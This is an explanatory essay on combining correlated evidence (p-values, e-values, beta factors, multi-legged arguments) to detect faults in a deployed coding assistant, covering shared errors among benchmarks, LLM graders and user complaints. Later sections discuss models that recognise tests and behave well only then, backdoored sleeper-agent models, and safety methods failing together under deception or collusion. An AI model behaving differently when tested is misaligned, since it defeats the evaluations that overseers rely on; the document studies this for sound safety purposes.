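Suppose a fault would cost the company $100,000 if it continued all week. An investigation that would find it in time costs $1,000, so investigating is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 1%. Taking the assistant offline would prevent the same loss but costs $60,000 in lost business, so it is worthwhile only above 60%. If the probability is somewhere between 17% and 100%, depending on how the signals are related, the company should investigate in every case. Whether it should also take the assistant offline depends on how the signals are related, because 60% falls within that range.

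Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that the confidence we need depends on the decision. The company should report the whole range and compare it with the threshold for each action. A single figure from the middle would make the shutdown look like a close call. It may instead be clearly right or clearly wrong, depending on something the company could investigate.

### Combining p-values

The bounds above use the rate at which each signal fires when there is a fault. A company with few past faults may not know that rate, but it can still use a p-value to measure how unusual a reading is for a fault-free week. In such weeks, a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs at most 1% of the time.

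Suppose the benchmark, the log monitor and the model grader each give a p-value of 0.01. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, multiplies them to get 0.000001. Three independent p-values give a product that small in about 1.1 of every 10,000 fault-free weeks, so the combined p-value is about 0.00011. But if the three signals are copies of one another, all three p-values are 0.01 or lower in one of every 100 fault-free weeks. The correct combined p-value is then 0.01, and Fisher's is about ninety times too small.

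Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, give rules for combining p-values that are valid under any dependence. The simplest is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values and gives 0.03 here. It is valid because the probability that at least one of three readings is this extreme cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

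Another rule is to double the average, which gives 0.02. The average alone can be too low. Suppose the second of two p-values equals 0.02 minus the first whenever the first is below 0.02, and equals the first otherwise. Each is a valid p-value by itself, but their average is exactly 0.01 in 2% of fault-free weeks, when a valid p-value would be that low in at most 1%. Vovk and Wang credit the rule to Rüschendorf and, independently, Meng, and note that no factor smaller than 2 is sufficient in general.

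The largest p-value is also valid without any correction, since all three can be small only if any given one of them is. The best rule depends on the pattern of the readings:

| Rule | Dependence allowed | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.001, 0.2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | None | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Twice the average | Any | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Largest | Any | 0.01 | 0.5 |

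Bonferroni does well when one signal is extreme and the others are ordinary, and the other two cautious rules do well when all the signals agree. The company has to choose its rule before it sees the readings, because it loses the guarantee if it tries all three rules and reports the smallest result.

### Combining e-values

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when there is no fault. The company's likelihood ratios are e-values. A signal that fires has a ratio of 8, and a silent one has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The average over fault-free weeks is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (0.2 / 0.9) = 1.

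*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) interprets an e-value as the total payout, in dollars, from a $1 bet against the hypothesis being tested, which here is that there is no fault. If there is no fault, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit.

With three signals, she can bet on the first, then put all her winnings on the second, and then on the third. This multiplies the e-values, so three e-values of 8 turn her dollar into $512. If the signals are independent, she still cannot expect a profit in fault-free weeks. But if they are copies of one another, she wins all three bets in 10% of those weeks and her average return is over $51, so the product is no longer an e-value.

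Alternatively, she can split her dollar equally among the three bets. Her return is then the average of the e-values, which is 8 if all three signals fire. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whatever the dependence, so this rule always gives a valid e-value. Vovk and Wang also proved that whenever another rule with this guarantee treats the signals alike and gives a result above 1, the average is at least as high.

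*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) shows that some stronger rules, including averages of products, remain valid if the e-values are negatively dependent, which means roughly that high values occur together no more often than by chance. Signals with a shared error source tend to be high together more often than that, so the company cannot use this result.

An e-value of 8 or more occurs in at most one in eight fault-free weeks. If it occurred more often, those weeks alone would raise the average e-value above 1.

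But an e-value of 8 does not mean that the odds of a fault are 8 to 1. The guarantee covers only fault-free weeks, whereas the posterior odds also depend on the prior and on how often the signals occur together when there is a fault. For a single signal, the e-value of 8 is also the likelihood ratio. When all three signals occur, the average e-value is still 8, but the joint likelihood ratio could be as low as 4. Using the average in Bayes' rule would then give a 30% probability of a fault when the correct figure was 17%.

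The company can also combine evidence over time. Vovk and Wang show that multiplying e-values that arrive in sequence is valid if each still averages at most 1 given everything that came before. The company could therefore average the three signals within each week and multiply the results across weeks. If all three fired two weeks running, the result would be 64. Multiplying fails if damage to the stored copies tends to last from one week to the next, because a false alarm one week then makes another more likely the next.

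Some signals may come with p-values and others with e-values. Vovk and Wang give formulas for converting between them, but converting loses some of the evidence. One standard formula, 1 / (2√*p*), turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. The only efficient way to convert back is to take the reciprocal, which gives a p-value of 0.2. It is therefore better to keep all the signals in one form from the start.

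### What past records can tell

Records of fault-free weeks can narrow the range. Suppose the company has records of 100 such weeks, and the three signals never all fired in the same week. If they fired together in more than about 3% of fault-free weeks, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no such week in 100. If we take 3% as the upper limit, the joint ratio is at least 0.4 / 0.03, or about 13, and the minimum probability of a fault rises from 17% to 41%. Two years of records therefore help a good deal, but not enough to justify taking the assistant offline.

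Other industries collect far more data. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, which covers common-cause failures in American nuclear plants, uses the most recent 15 years of reports. Most software companies keep the same alarms for far less time.

Fault-free records may show how often the signals coincide by mistake, but not how often they coincide when something is wrong, which the company also needs to know. A fault can itself create a new dependence, for instance by slowing the computers that run all three alarms. An unnoticed fault in the supposedly fault-free weeks would also distort the estimate, by making the signals look as if they shared an error source.

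Even an accurate estimate can go out of date. If the company moves three separate alarms to one data store, its old records are of little use for predicting how often the alarms will fail together. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety research papers can likewise start to fail together, for instance if they all assumed that an AI system cannot manipulate its own training and a new system learns to do so.

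### The beta-factor model

Engineers often have to estimate joint failures with little data. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes a common method, which attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. Typical common causes include vibration, temperature and bad maintenance.

Suppose two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and a shared cause accounts for 10% of those false alarms. The shared cause sets off both monitors with probability 0.001. Each monitor also raises independent false alarms with probability 0.009, so

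P(both) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

If the monitors were fully independent, the probability of a joint false alarm would be 0.0001. A shared fraction of 10% makes joint false alarms about eleven times as frequent, and even 1% would nearly double them.

The beta-factor model assumes that the common cause always sets off every component. In the earlier example, damaged copies accounted for 72% of each signal's false alarms but set off each signal only 90% of the time. The model would put the joint false-alarm rate at 0.072 instead of 0.058, a cautious overestimate. Nuclear engineers also use alpha factors, which record what fraction of failure events involve one component, two components and so on. These are more realistic but need more data.

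Choosing β is the hard part. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, experts answer a checklist about a system's design and operation, then convert their scores into an estimate. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the model for software, where operating data on common failures are scarce, and looked for attributes of the software that could make redundant components fail together. The company could ask similar questions about its monitors, such as whether they read the same logs or use the same language model. The answers would show which pairs of monitors it should not treat as independent, though they would not give a precise β.

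### Safety arguments with several legs

Engineers also combine different lines of argument, or "legs", to support the claim that a system is safe. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether diverse arguments could strengthen such claims the way diverse designs make software-based systems more dependable.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses an argument with two legs for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The first leg is a long series of tests without a failure, as judged by an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. The second leg is a verification that the software meets its written specification, which helps little if the specification is wrong. Errors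 in the oracle and the specification may occur together, because people who misunderstand what the system should do can put the same mistake into both.

They modelled this with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. In one example, either leg alone left a 12% probability that the claim was false, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two 12% probabilities would have given 1.4%.

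The result can depend heavily on the shared weakness. In another of their examples, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt remaining after both legs succeed is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. The test and verification results are the same either way, so this more than 400-fold difference comes entirely from a judgement about how hidden errors in the specification and the oracle are related.

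A favourable second leg can reduce confidence. In an extreme example, successful tests raised confidence in the claim from 80% to 99.96%, but successful verification then lowered it to 96.7%. In the model, a system always passes verification against a wrong specification but may fail against a correct one. Passing therefore raised the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. When the specification was wrong, the oracle used to judge the tests was usually wrong too, which undermined the test results. Littlewood and Wright question whether anyone would hold the beliefs in this example, and leave open whether the effect occurs in practice.

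The tables in a Bayesian network can therefore give a false impression of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of them based on Bayesian networks, and got implausible results from all twelve by altering the examples their creators had used. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks mainly for "what if" experiments with a range of probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the absolute values from their later method for calculating confidence have little significance and are useful only for comparisons.

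The company can run such an experiment on its three signals. If storage damage occurs in 0.1% of weeks, the probability of a fault after all three fire is 94%. At 1% it is 77%, and at the 8% assumed earlier it is 32%. The probability falls to the 60% threshold for a shutdown when damage occurs in about one week out of forty. The engineers may not be able to say how strongly their signals depend on one another, but they can probably say whether storage damage is more or less common than that.

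### Do cautious rules miss real faults?

Cautious rules reduce false alarms partly by ignoring evidence that may be good. Vovk and Wang acknowledge that averaging e-values has very little power to detect a real effect when the data are independent. Suppose the company acts only on an e-value of at least 100, so that it acts in at most 1% of fault-free weeks. If the signals are independent, multiplying would detect 51% of faults, since the product reaches 512 whenever all three fire. The average can never exceed 8, so a company that used it would never act.

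This is a serious objection to using one strict standard for every action. An investigation that takes little effort doesn't need an e-value of 100. Suppose the company investigates whenever the average e-value is at least 5. It will then investigate whenever two of the three signals fire, because that makes the average 5.4. However the signals depend on one another, this rule triggers an investigation in at least 70% of weeks with a fault and at most 15% of weeks without one. The 70% follows from the signals' individual rates, which imply that an average of 2.4 signals fire in a week with a fault. That number would be lower if two or more signals fired in fewer than 70% of those weeks.

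The company can also average only the signals it has reason to think are dependent. The three automatic signals all use the stored copies, so it should average them. User complaints do not use the copies, so if nothing else links them to the automatic signals in fault-free weeks, the company can multiply the automatic signals' average of 8 by the complaints' ratio of 8 to get an e-value of 64. An e-value that high would occur in at most 1.6% of fault-free weeks, however the three automatic signals depend on one another.

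## When do benchmarks and model graders repeat one another's errors?

The company can average dependent signals and multiply independent ones only if it knows which are which. The dependence was easy to see in the three automatic signals, because they all relied on the same stored copies. Tests of language models can depend on one another in ways that are harder to see.

Suppose the company adds a second coding benchmark, and both scores fall in the same week. Both benchmarks may include questions taken from the same websites, along with their mistakes. The same harness (the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and settings) may run both tests, and the same model grader may mark both. The assistant may have met some of the questions in its training data, which raises its scores without making it better at coding. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

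Expert review can miss flawed questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that experts had reviewed. Among the questions that nearly every model failed, some referred to a document that the prompt did not include, and one offered the answer "thirty percent (10%)". Testing more models on these flawed questions would have produced more failures but no new information.

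The harness can also cause correlated errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates, and some models received different versions of the prompts in different runs. For one of these models, errors in answers from the same run had a correlation of up to 0.65. The correlation nearly vanished once the researchers measured each answer against the average for its run.

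In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models forecast events whose outcomes were already known. All three were right with extreme confidence on 27% of the questions, and Spiro flagged the answers to those questions as likely to have leaked into the training data.

### Questions that come in groups

A single benchmark can also repeat itself. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard remedy from the social sciences to tests of language models. It corrects the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score:

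SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

*n* is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question *i*, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair twice. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If scores within a group are always identical, each group counts as a single question.

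Miller applied this to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the factor by which the standard error grew gives the number of independent questions that would yield an equally precise estimate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error multiplied by | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
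| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Under the effective-number formula, MGSM's figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between the scores on two translations of the same problem.

Suppose the company's benchmark draws 1,000 new questions each week, ten about each of 100 codebases, and the assistant normally scores 80%. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and a drop of four points or more would happen by chance less than one week in a thousand. With MGSM's correlation, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and such a drop would happen by chance about one week in twenty.

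If the benchmark asks the same questions every week, Miller recommends comparing the weeks question by question, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The groups still matter, because a fault that affects one codebase may change all ten of its scores.

Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a benchmark score less than asking new questions does. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited answers would cut it by no more than two-thirds. *GYROval* (2026) links this to an error that Hurlbert called "sacrificial pseudoreplication", which means treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many. The same mistake is easy to make with graders. Hossain and colleagues had ten AI judges compare pairs of responses. They found a significant preference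 in 79% of samples of 100 pairs when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

*evalci* (2026) provides software for the correction, estimating uncertainty by resampling whole groups instead of single questions. According to *GYROval*, however, the correction understates the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups, so a company with twenty codebases should regard even the corrected error as too small. A researcher who ranks 11 to 20 models, and so treats each model as a group, will get false positives in 8% to 12% of tests instead of the intended 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to confidence intervals based on such corrected errors for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

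### How often do models make the same mistake?

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

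Models with nothing in common might still agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. On the Colombian law questions, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

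That comparison does not prove that the errors were correlated, because a vote counts weak and strong models equally. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, but if models with these accuracies had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

Spiro's forecasting study measured how strongly models' errors correlate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 events. The error was that probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that correlation, three forecasts count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasts, though Spiro reports roughly 1.3.

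Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they share no false beliefs, because both miss each outcome by the same amount. The 0.77 correlation is the right number for working out how much averaging helps, but it overstates how much the models' misconceptions overlap. The models do seem to share some misconceptions, since all three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

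Fortuna and Bertalanič avoided this difficulty by asking about fixed quantities. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions and split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = the model's average error + its extra error on this question + the chance error of this answer

They measured errors in powers of ten. Across the questions, the second part accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. Averaging many answers to a question reduces only the third part. The error of a team of thirty copies of a model was therefore only 1.7% smaller than that of a single copy (the median across models). If the answers had been unbiased on each question, it would have been 74% to 79% smaller. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models are worth about 1.7.

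Once we know the model and the question, knowing the error of one answer barely helps us predict the error of the next. The answers therefore meet Reichenbach's condition for a common cause, but this does not make them good evidence about the quantity they estimate, because it is the model's mistaken idea of the answer that screens them off from one another.

Fortuna and Bertalanič could not establish why different models get the same questions wrong. The models may have learned from similar texts, or the questions may mislead everyone. Errors in the official answer key are not the main reason, since removing the suspicious questions changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

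Better models do not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

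Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so a similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than that. Flawed questions may partly explain why more capable models make more similar errors. As models improve, questions with a wrong official answer make up a larger share of their recorded errors, and good models would tend to agree on those questions. A more capable grader will still make fewer mistakes overall, but the company should expect the assistant to share a larger proportion of them.

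### Does it help to use models from different companies?

The studies disagree about how much more often models make the same errors when they share a company, architecture or model family. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised it by only 2 points. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

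Fortuna and Bertalanič, by contrast, could not distinguish models of one family from other models. Hossain and colleagues concluded that model family does not by itself explain shared errors, although they found a clear family difference in one dataset. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by their answers, the groups reflected ability rather than manufacturer. For example, Claude Opus was grouped with Gemini instead of Claude Sonnet.

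Differences in method may explain much of this conflict. The larger leaderboard has about 60,000 pairs of models and Fortuna and Bertalanič's study only 105, so they could easily have missed a small family effect. Manrique and colleagues counted all agreement, including on correct answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, so strong models would have grouped together regardless of who made them. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 judges differ in their prompts as well as their models, so some pairs within a family may be one model under two prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of family.

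Models from the same family probably share some additional errors, but this effect is smaller than the overlap among all the models. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the larger leaderboard, when two models with different makers and architectures were both wrong, they still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Using a grader from another company therefore leaves most of the dependence in place.

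### Graders that share the assistant's mistakes

If an update makes the assistant recommend an outdated function, and the model grader also treats that function as current, the grader will mark the replies as correct and the score will not fall.

The effect can be large. Suppose the grader compares each reply with its own answer, which is wrong on 20% of questions. Before a fault, the assistant is right on 90% of questions, and both are wrong on 8%. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found on their smaller leaderboard. The grader then wrongly passes 4.8% of all replies and wrongly fails the 12% where only its own answer is wrong, so the measured score is about 83%.

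A fault now lowers the assistant's true score to 70%, and the assistant and the grader are both wrong on 15% of questions. The grader wrongly passes 9% of replies and wrongly fails 5%, so the measured score is 74%. The measured score has dropped by only 9 points, although the true score has dropped by 20. A company that expects real faults to produce large drops would give this drop too little weight.

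Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and tested model against known answers.

Goel and colleagues tested whether model judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the official solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, every judge still tended to give higher scores to models whose choices were more like its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Excluding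 the tested model and its relatives from the panel is therefore not enough to make the grading neutral.

### What is a mixed panel worth?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. By the effective-number formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or odds of 10 to 1. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts, or odds of about 10,000 to 1.

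Differences in item difficulty explain little of the shortfall. Kohli simulated independent judges that found the same items difficult, and they still did much better than the real panel. Weighting the judges by accuracy did not help much. Across four datasets, the methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they used the correct answers.

On Kohli's three sentence-based datasets, the panel matched its best judge on one and did worse on the other two. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges, equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, outperformed every member. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but none of the 4,928 combinations they tried was significantly better than a team made up of its best member.

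A mixed panel can be worth using even if it doesn't beat the best single judge. A company can identify the best judge only by testing all of them on questions with known answers, and the ranking may change with the next task. A panel protects the company against picking a bad judge. If it already has a good set of questions with known answers and one judge does clearly better on them, it should probably use that judge.

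Adding graders from new families helps more than giving the same grader new prompts. With *SynthAVE*'s correlations, the effective-number formula treats five judges from five families as equivalent to 2.1 independent judges. Judges from a single family could never be equivalent to more than 1.9, however many the company used. Adding judges to a mixed panel also soon brings little extra independence. Kohli's first five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine.

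Letting the models discuss their answers can make their shared errors harder to detect without reducing them. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error on each question unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers would have had hardly any more reason to trust them, despite the much closer agreement. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, altered the teams' errors by about 1% at most.

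The largest gains should come from a different kind of check, such as running the code that the assistant wrote. But Afrin and Shihab show that when researchers measure the judges' errors against a single imperfect check, the check's mistakes look exactly like a mistake that all the judges share. They recommend using two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test of the code and a separate judge. Errors that show up against both are more likely to be the judges' own.

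Such checks matter more when a company uses the panel to choose between versions of its assistant. If the company scores many versions and releases the one with the highest score, it favours any version whose faults the panel overlooks. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the resulting exaggeration grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from 10 versions to 1,000 raises the part of the limit that comes from the search by about 70%.

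### When ten good results are worth little more than three

So far, shared errors have mostly distorted warnings, but they can also make good news look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that this can happen with their ten papers on scheming even if each paper is correct and reports its uncertainty honestly.

Suppose a safe model produces a good result in 90% of tests and an unsafe one in 30%, so each good result has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. There is also a 10% chance that an assumption behind the tests is false, in which case they show nothing and an unsafe model does as well as a safe one. For *n* good results that share this assumption,

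P(all good | safe) = 0.9ⁿ

P(all good | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ

joint ratio = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 3ⁿ)

The table compares this with tests whose assumptions are certain to be true, and with tests that each rely on a separate assumption with a 10% chance of being false.

| Good results | Assumptions certain | Separate assumptions | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
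| 2 | 9 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 98 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9,537 | 10 |

Each paper taken alone is equally doubtful in the last two columns. Ten results have a joint ratio of about 10 in the column where they share an assumption, and more than 9,000 in the other. The ratio of 10 is the cap for an error source with a 10% chance. If the prior probability that the model is unsafe is 20%, ten good results that share an assumption lower it to 2.4%.

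The good results don't support the assumption either. With the same prior, they raise the probability that it is false from 10% to about 12%, because we would expect good results if the tests passed every model. A check that reduced the probability of a false assumption to 1% would raise the joint ratio to about 100.

The joint ratio of 10 depends on how often the tests pass a model when their shared assumption is false. If that rate were 60% instead of 90%, an unsafe model would rarely pass all ten tests, and the joint ratio would be about 500. The dangerous assumptions are those that, when false, make every test likely to pass an unsafe model.

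Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI systems do more of the safety research. Copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes, and they can write more papers than anyone can compare. One remedy would be to rely on a few key papers, but if an AI system selects them, the conclusion depends on that system's judgement about which papers matter.

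### Models that recognise a test

Many safety tests share the assumption that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, can make this assumption false for all of them at once. A model that would misbehave in use but is careful whenever it detects a test would do well on tests of honesty, obedience and sabotage.

Passing many tests is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model recognises the tests all together rather than one by one. Suppose an unsafe model passes 90% of the tests it recognises and 30% of the others, while a safe model passes 90% of all tests. If the unsafe model recognises each test independently half the time, it passes 60% overall. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the safe model, and ten passes have a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the unsafe model instead has a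 50% chance of recognising every test and a 50% chance of recognising none, a single pass still has a ratio of 1.5, but ten passes have a ratio of only about 2. Ten tests that look alike are closer to the second case.

A test can accidentally reveal to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that saves a test of scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the tested model can read the name. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and they add that models can pick up clues about a text's author that a human reviewer would not think to check for.

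*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes experiments that show how a model could still behave differently in tests after safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Such a model passes every test that lacks the trigger. But the researchers planted the trigger, so the experiments do not measure how often models learn by themselves to behave differently in tests. Dung and Mai say there is tentative evidence that models pretend to share human goals.

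Evaluation awareness of this kind casts doubt on good results much more than on bad ones. If a model misbehaves in a test, the possibility that it tries to look good in tests is no reason to dismiss the misbehaviour. Records of ordinary use are also less affected, provided the model cannot tell when somebody will read them.

### Safety methods that fail together

Developers often use several safety methods at once to guard against these uncertainties. Dung and Mai point out that ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same cases.

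Dung and Mai examined seven methods of making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The table gives their judgements for five of the methods and the six conditions that do not concern cost. Three of these methods are relatively cheap to add to current systems: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. The fourth is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The fifth, representation engineering, identifies the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty and alters it.

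| Condition | Three cheap training methods | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| The model learns to deceive early in its development | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Vulnerable, except human ratings | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
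| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| The model carries its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. "Vulnerable" means only that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two methods vulnerable to the same condition may still fail in different cases, so the table cannot provide a correlation for a formula.

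The table can still guide the choice of a second method. If a developer already trains on human ratings, adding ratings from another AI system would cover none of the gaps in the table and would introduce a risk of collusion. Debate would cover early deception if it works in practice, which Dung and Mai consider an open question. Representation engineering would cover three other gaps. Neither would help if the safety training itself carried over poorly to new situations.

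## How far do user complaints confirm one another?

In the running example, user complaints depend on neither the stored copies of replies nor the model grader, so they are a valuable outside check. So far, a burst of complaints has counted as a single signal with a likelihood ratio of 8. But a burst consists of many separate complaints, and how far they confirm one another depends on why each user wrote. Two hundred complaints may therefore amount to fewer than two hundred confirmations.

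### What a count of complaints measures

The number of complaints about a fault depends on several things besides the fault:

complaints = users × share affected × share who notice × share who then write in

Suppose 100,000 people use the coding assistant in a week and 2% of them receive a cut-off reply. Half of those notice, and 5% of those who notice write to the company, so it gets 50 complaints. The next week, a popular post tells users where to complain, and the share who write in rises to 10%. The company now gets 100 complaints, although the assistant cuts off as many replies as before. Doubling the number of users would also have doubled the complaints, and a new complaint button or a more noticeable fault might have done so too.

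All 50 extra complaints in this example are true. They are evidence that the fault exists, but not that it has grown. Publicity can also prompt complaints from people the fault didn't affect, such as a user whose connection dropped, so the count can rise even when there is no fault.

Suppose 50 complaints a week is normal and the company wants to know whether the share of users affected by a fault has doubled. If users decide independently whether to write, and their readiness to write never changes, weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A count of 100 is then about 240 million times as probable if the share has doubled as if it has not. Now suppose that in any week there is a 5% chance of a post that doubles the share who write in, whether or not the fault has grown. The ratio falls to about 19, because such a post is by far the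 most likely way for an unchanged fault to produce 100 complaints. If the company knows that such a post has appeared, it should expect about 100 complaints from an unchanged fault and about 200 from a doubled one.

Readiness to write also drifts for less visible reasons. Let *c* be the standard deviation of the share who write in, as a fraction of its average. As a measure of the share affected, *n* complaints are then worth about

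n / (1 + n × c²)

complaints from users whose readiness never varied. If *c* is 0.5, a hundred complaints are worth 3.8, and no number of complaints is worth more than 4.

### What drug regulators have learned

Doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm can report it to a national database. As with user complaints, most people who could make these spontaneous reports do not. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* estimates that spontaneous reporting misses about 95% of adverse reactions, and *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* puts the figure at more than 90%.

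In 2017, New Zealand's drug agency, Pharmac, moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. News outlets ran three articles about patients' side effects in February and April 2018, and the country's largest television news programme broadcast four items between September and November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports to the national database. There were 6 a month before any coverage, 25.5 a month around the print articles and 79 a month during the television coverage. The number did not differ significantly from the original 6 between the two waves of coverage or after the second.

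The count also became part of the publicity when the second television item told viewers that more than 200 people had reported adverse reactions. Anyone who reported a reaction after hearing this added to a count that had helped prompt them to report it.

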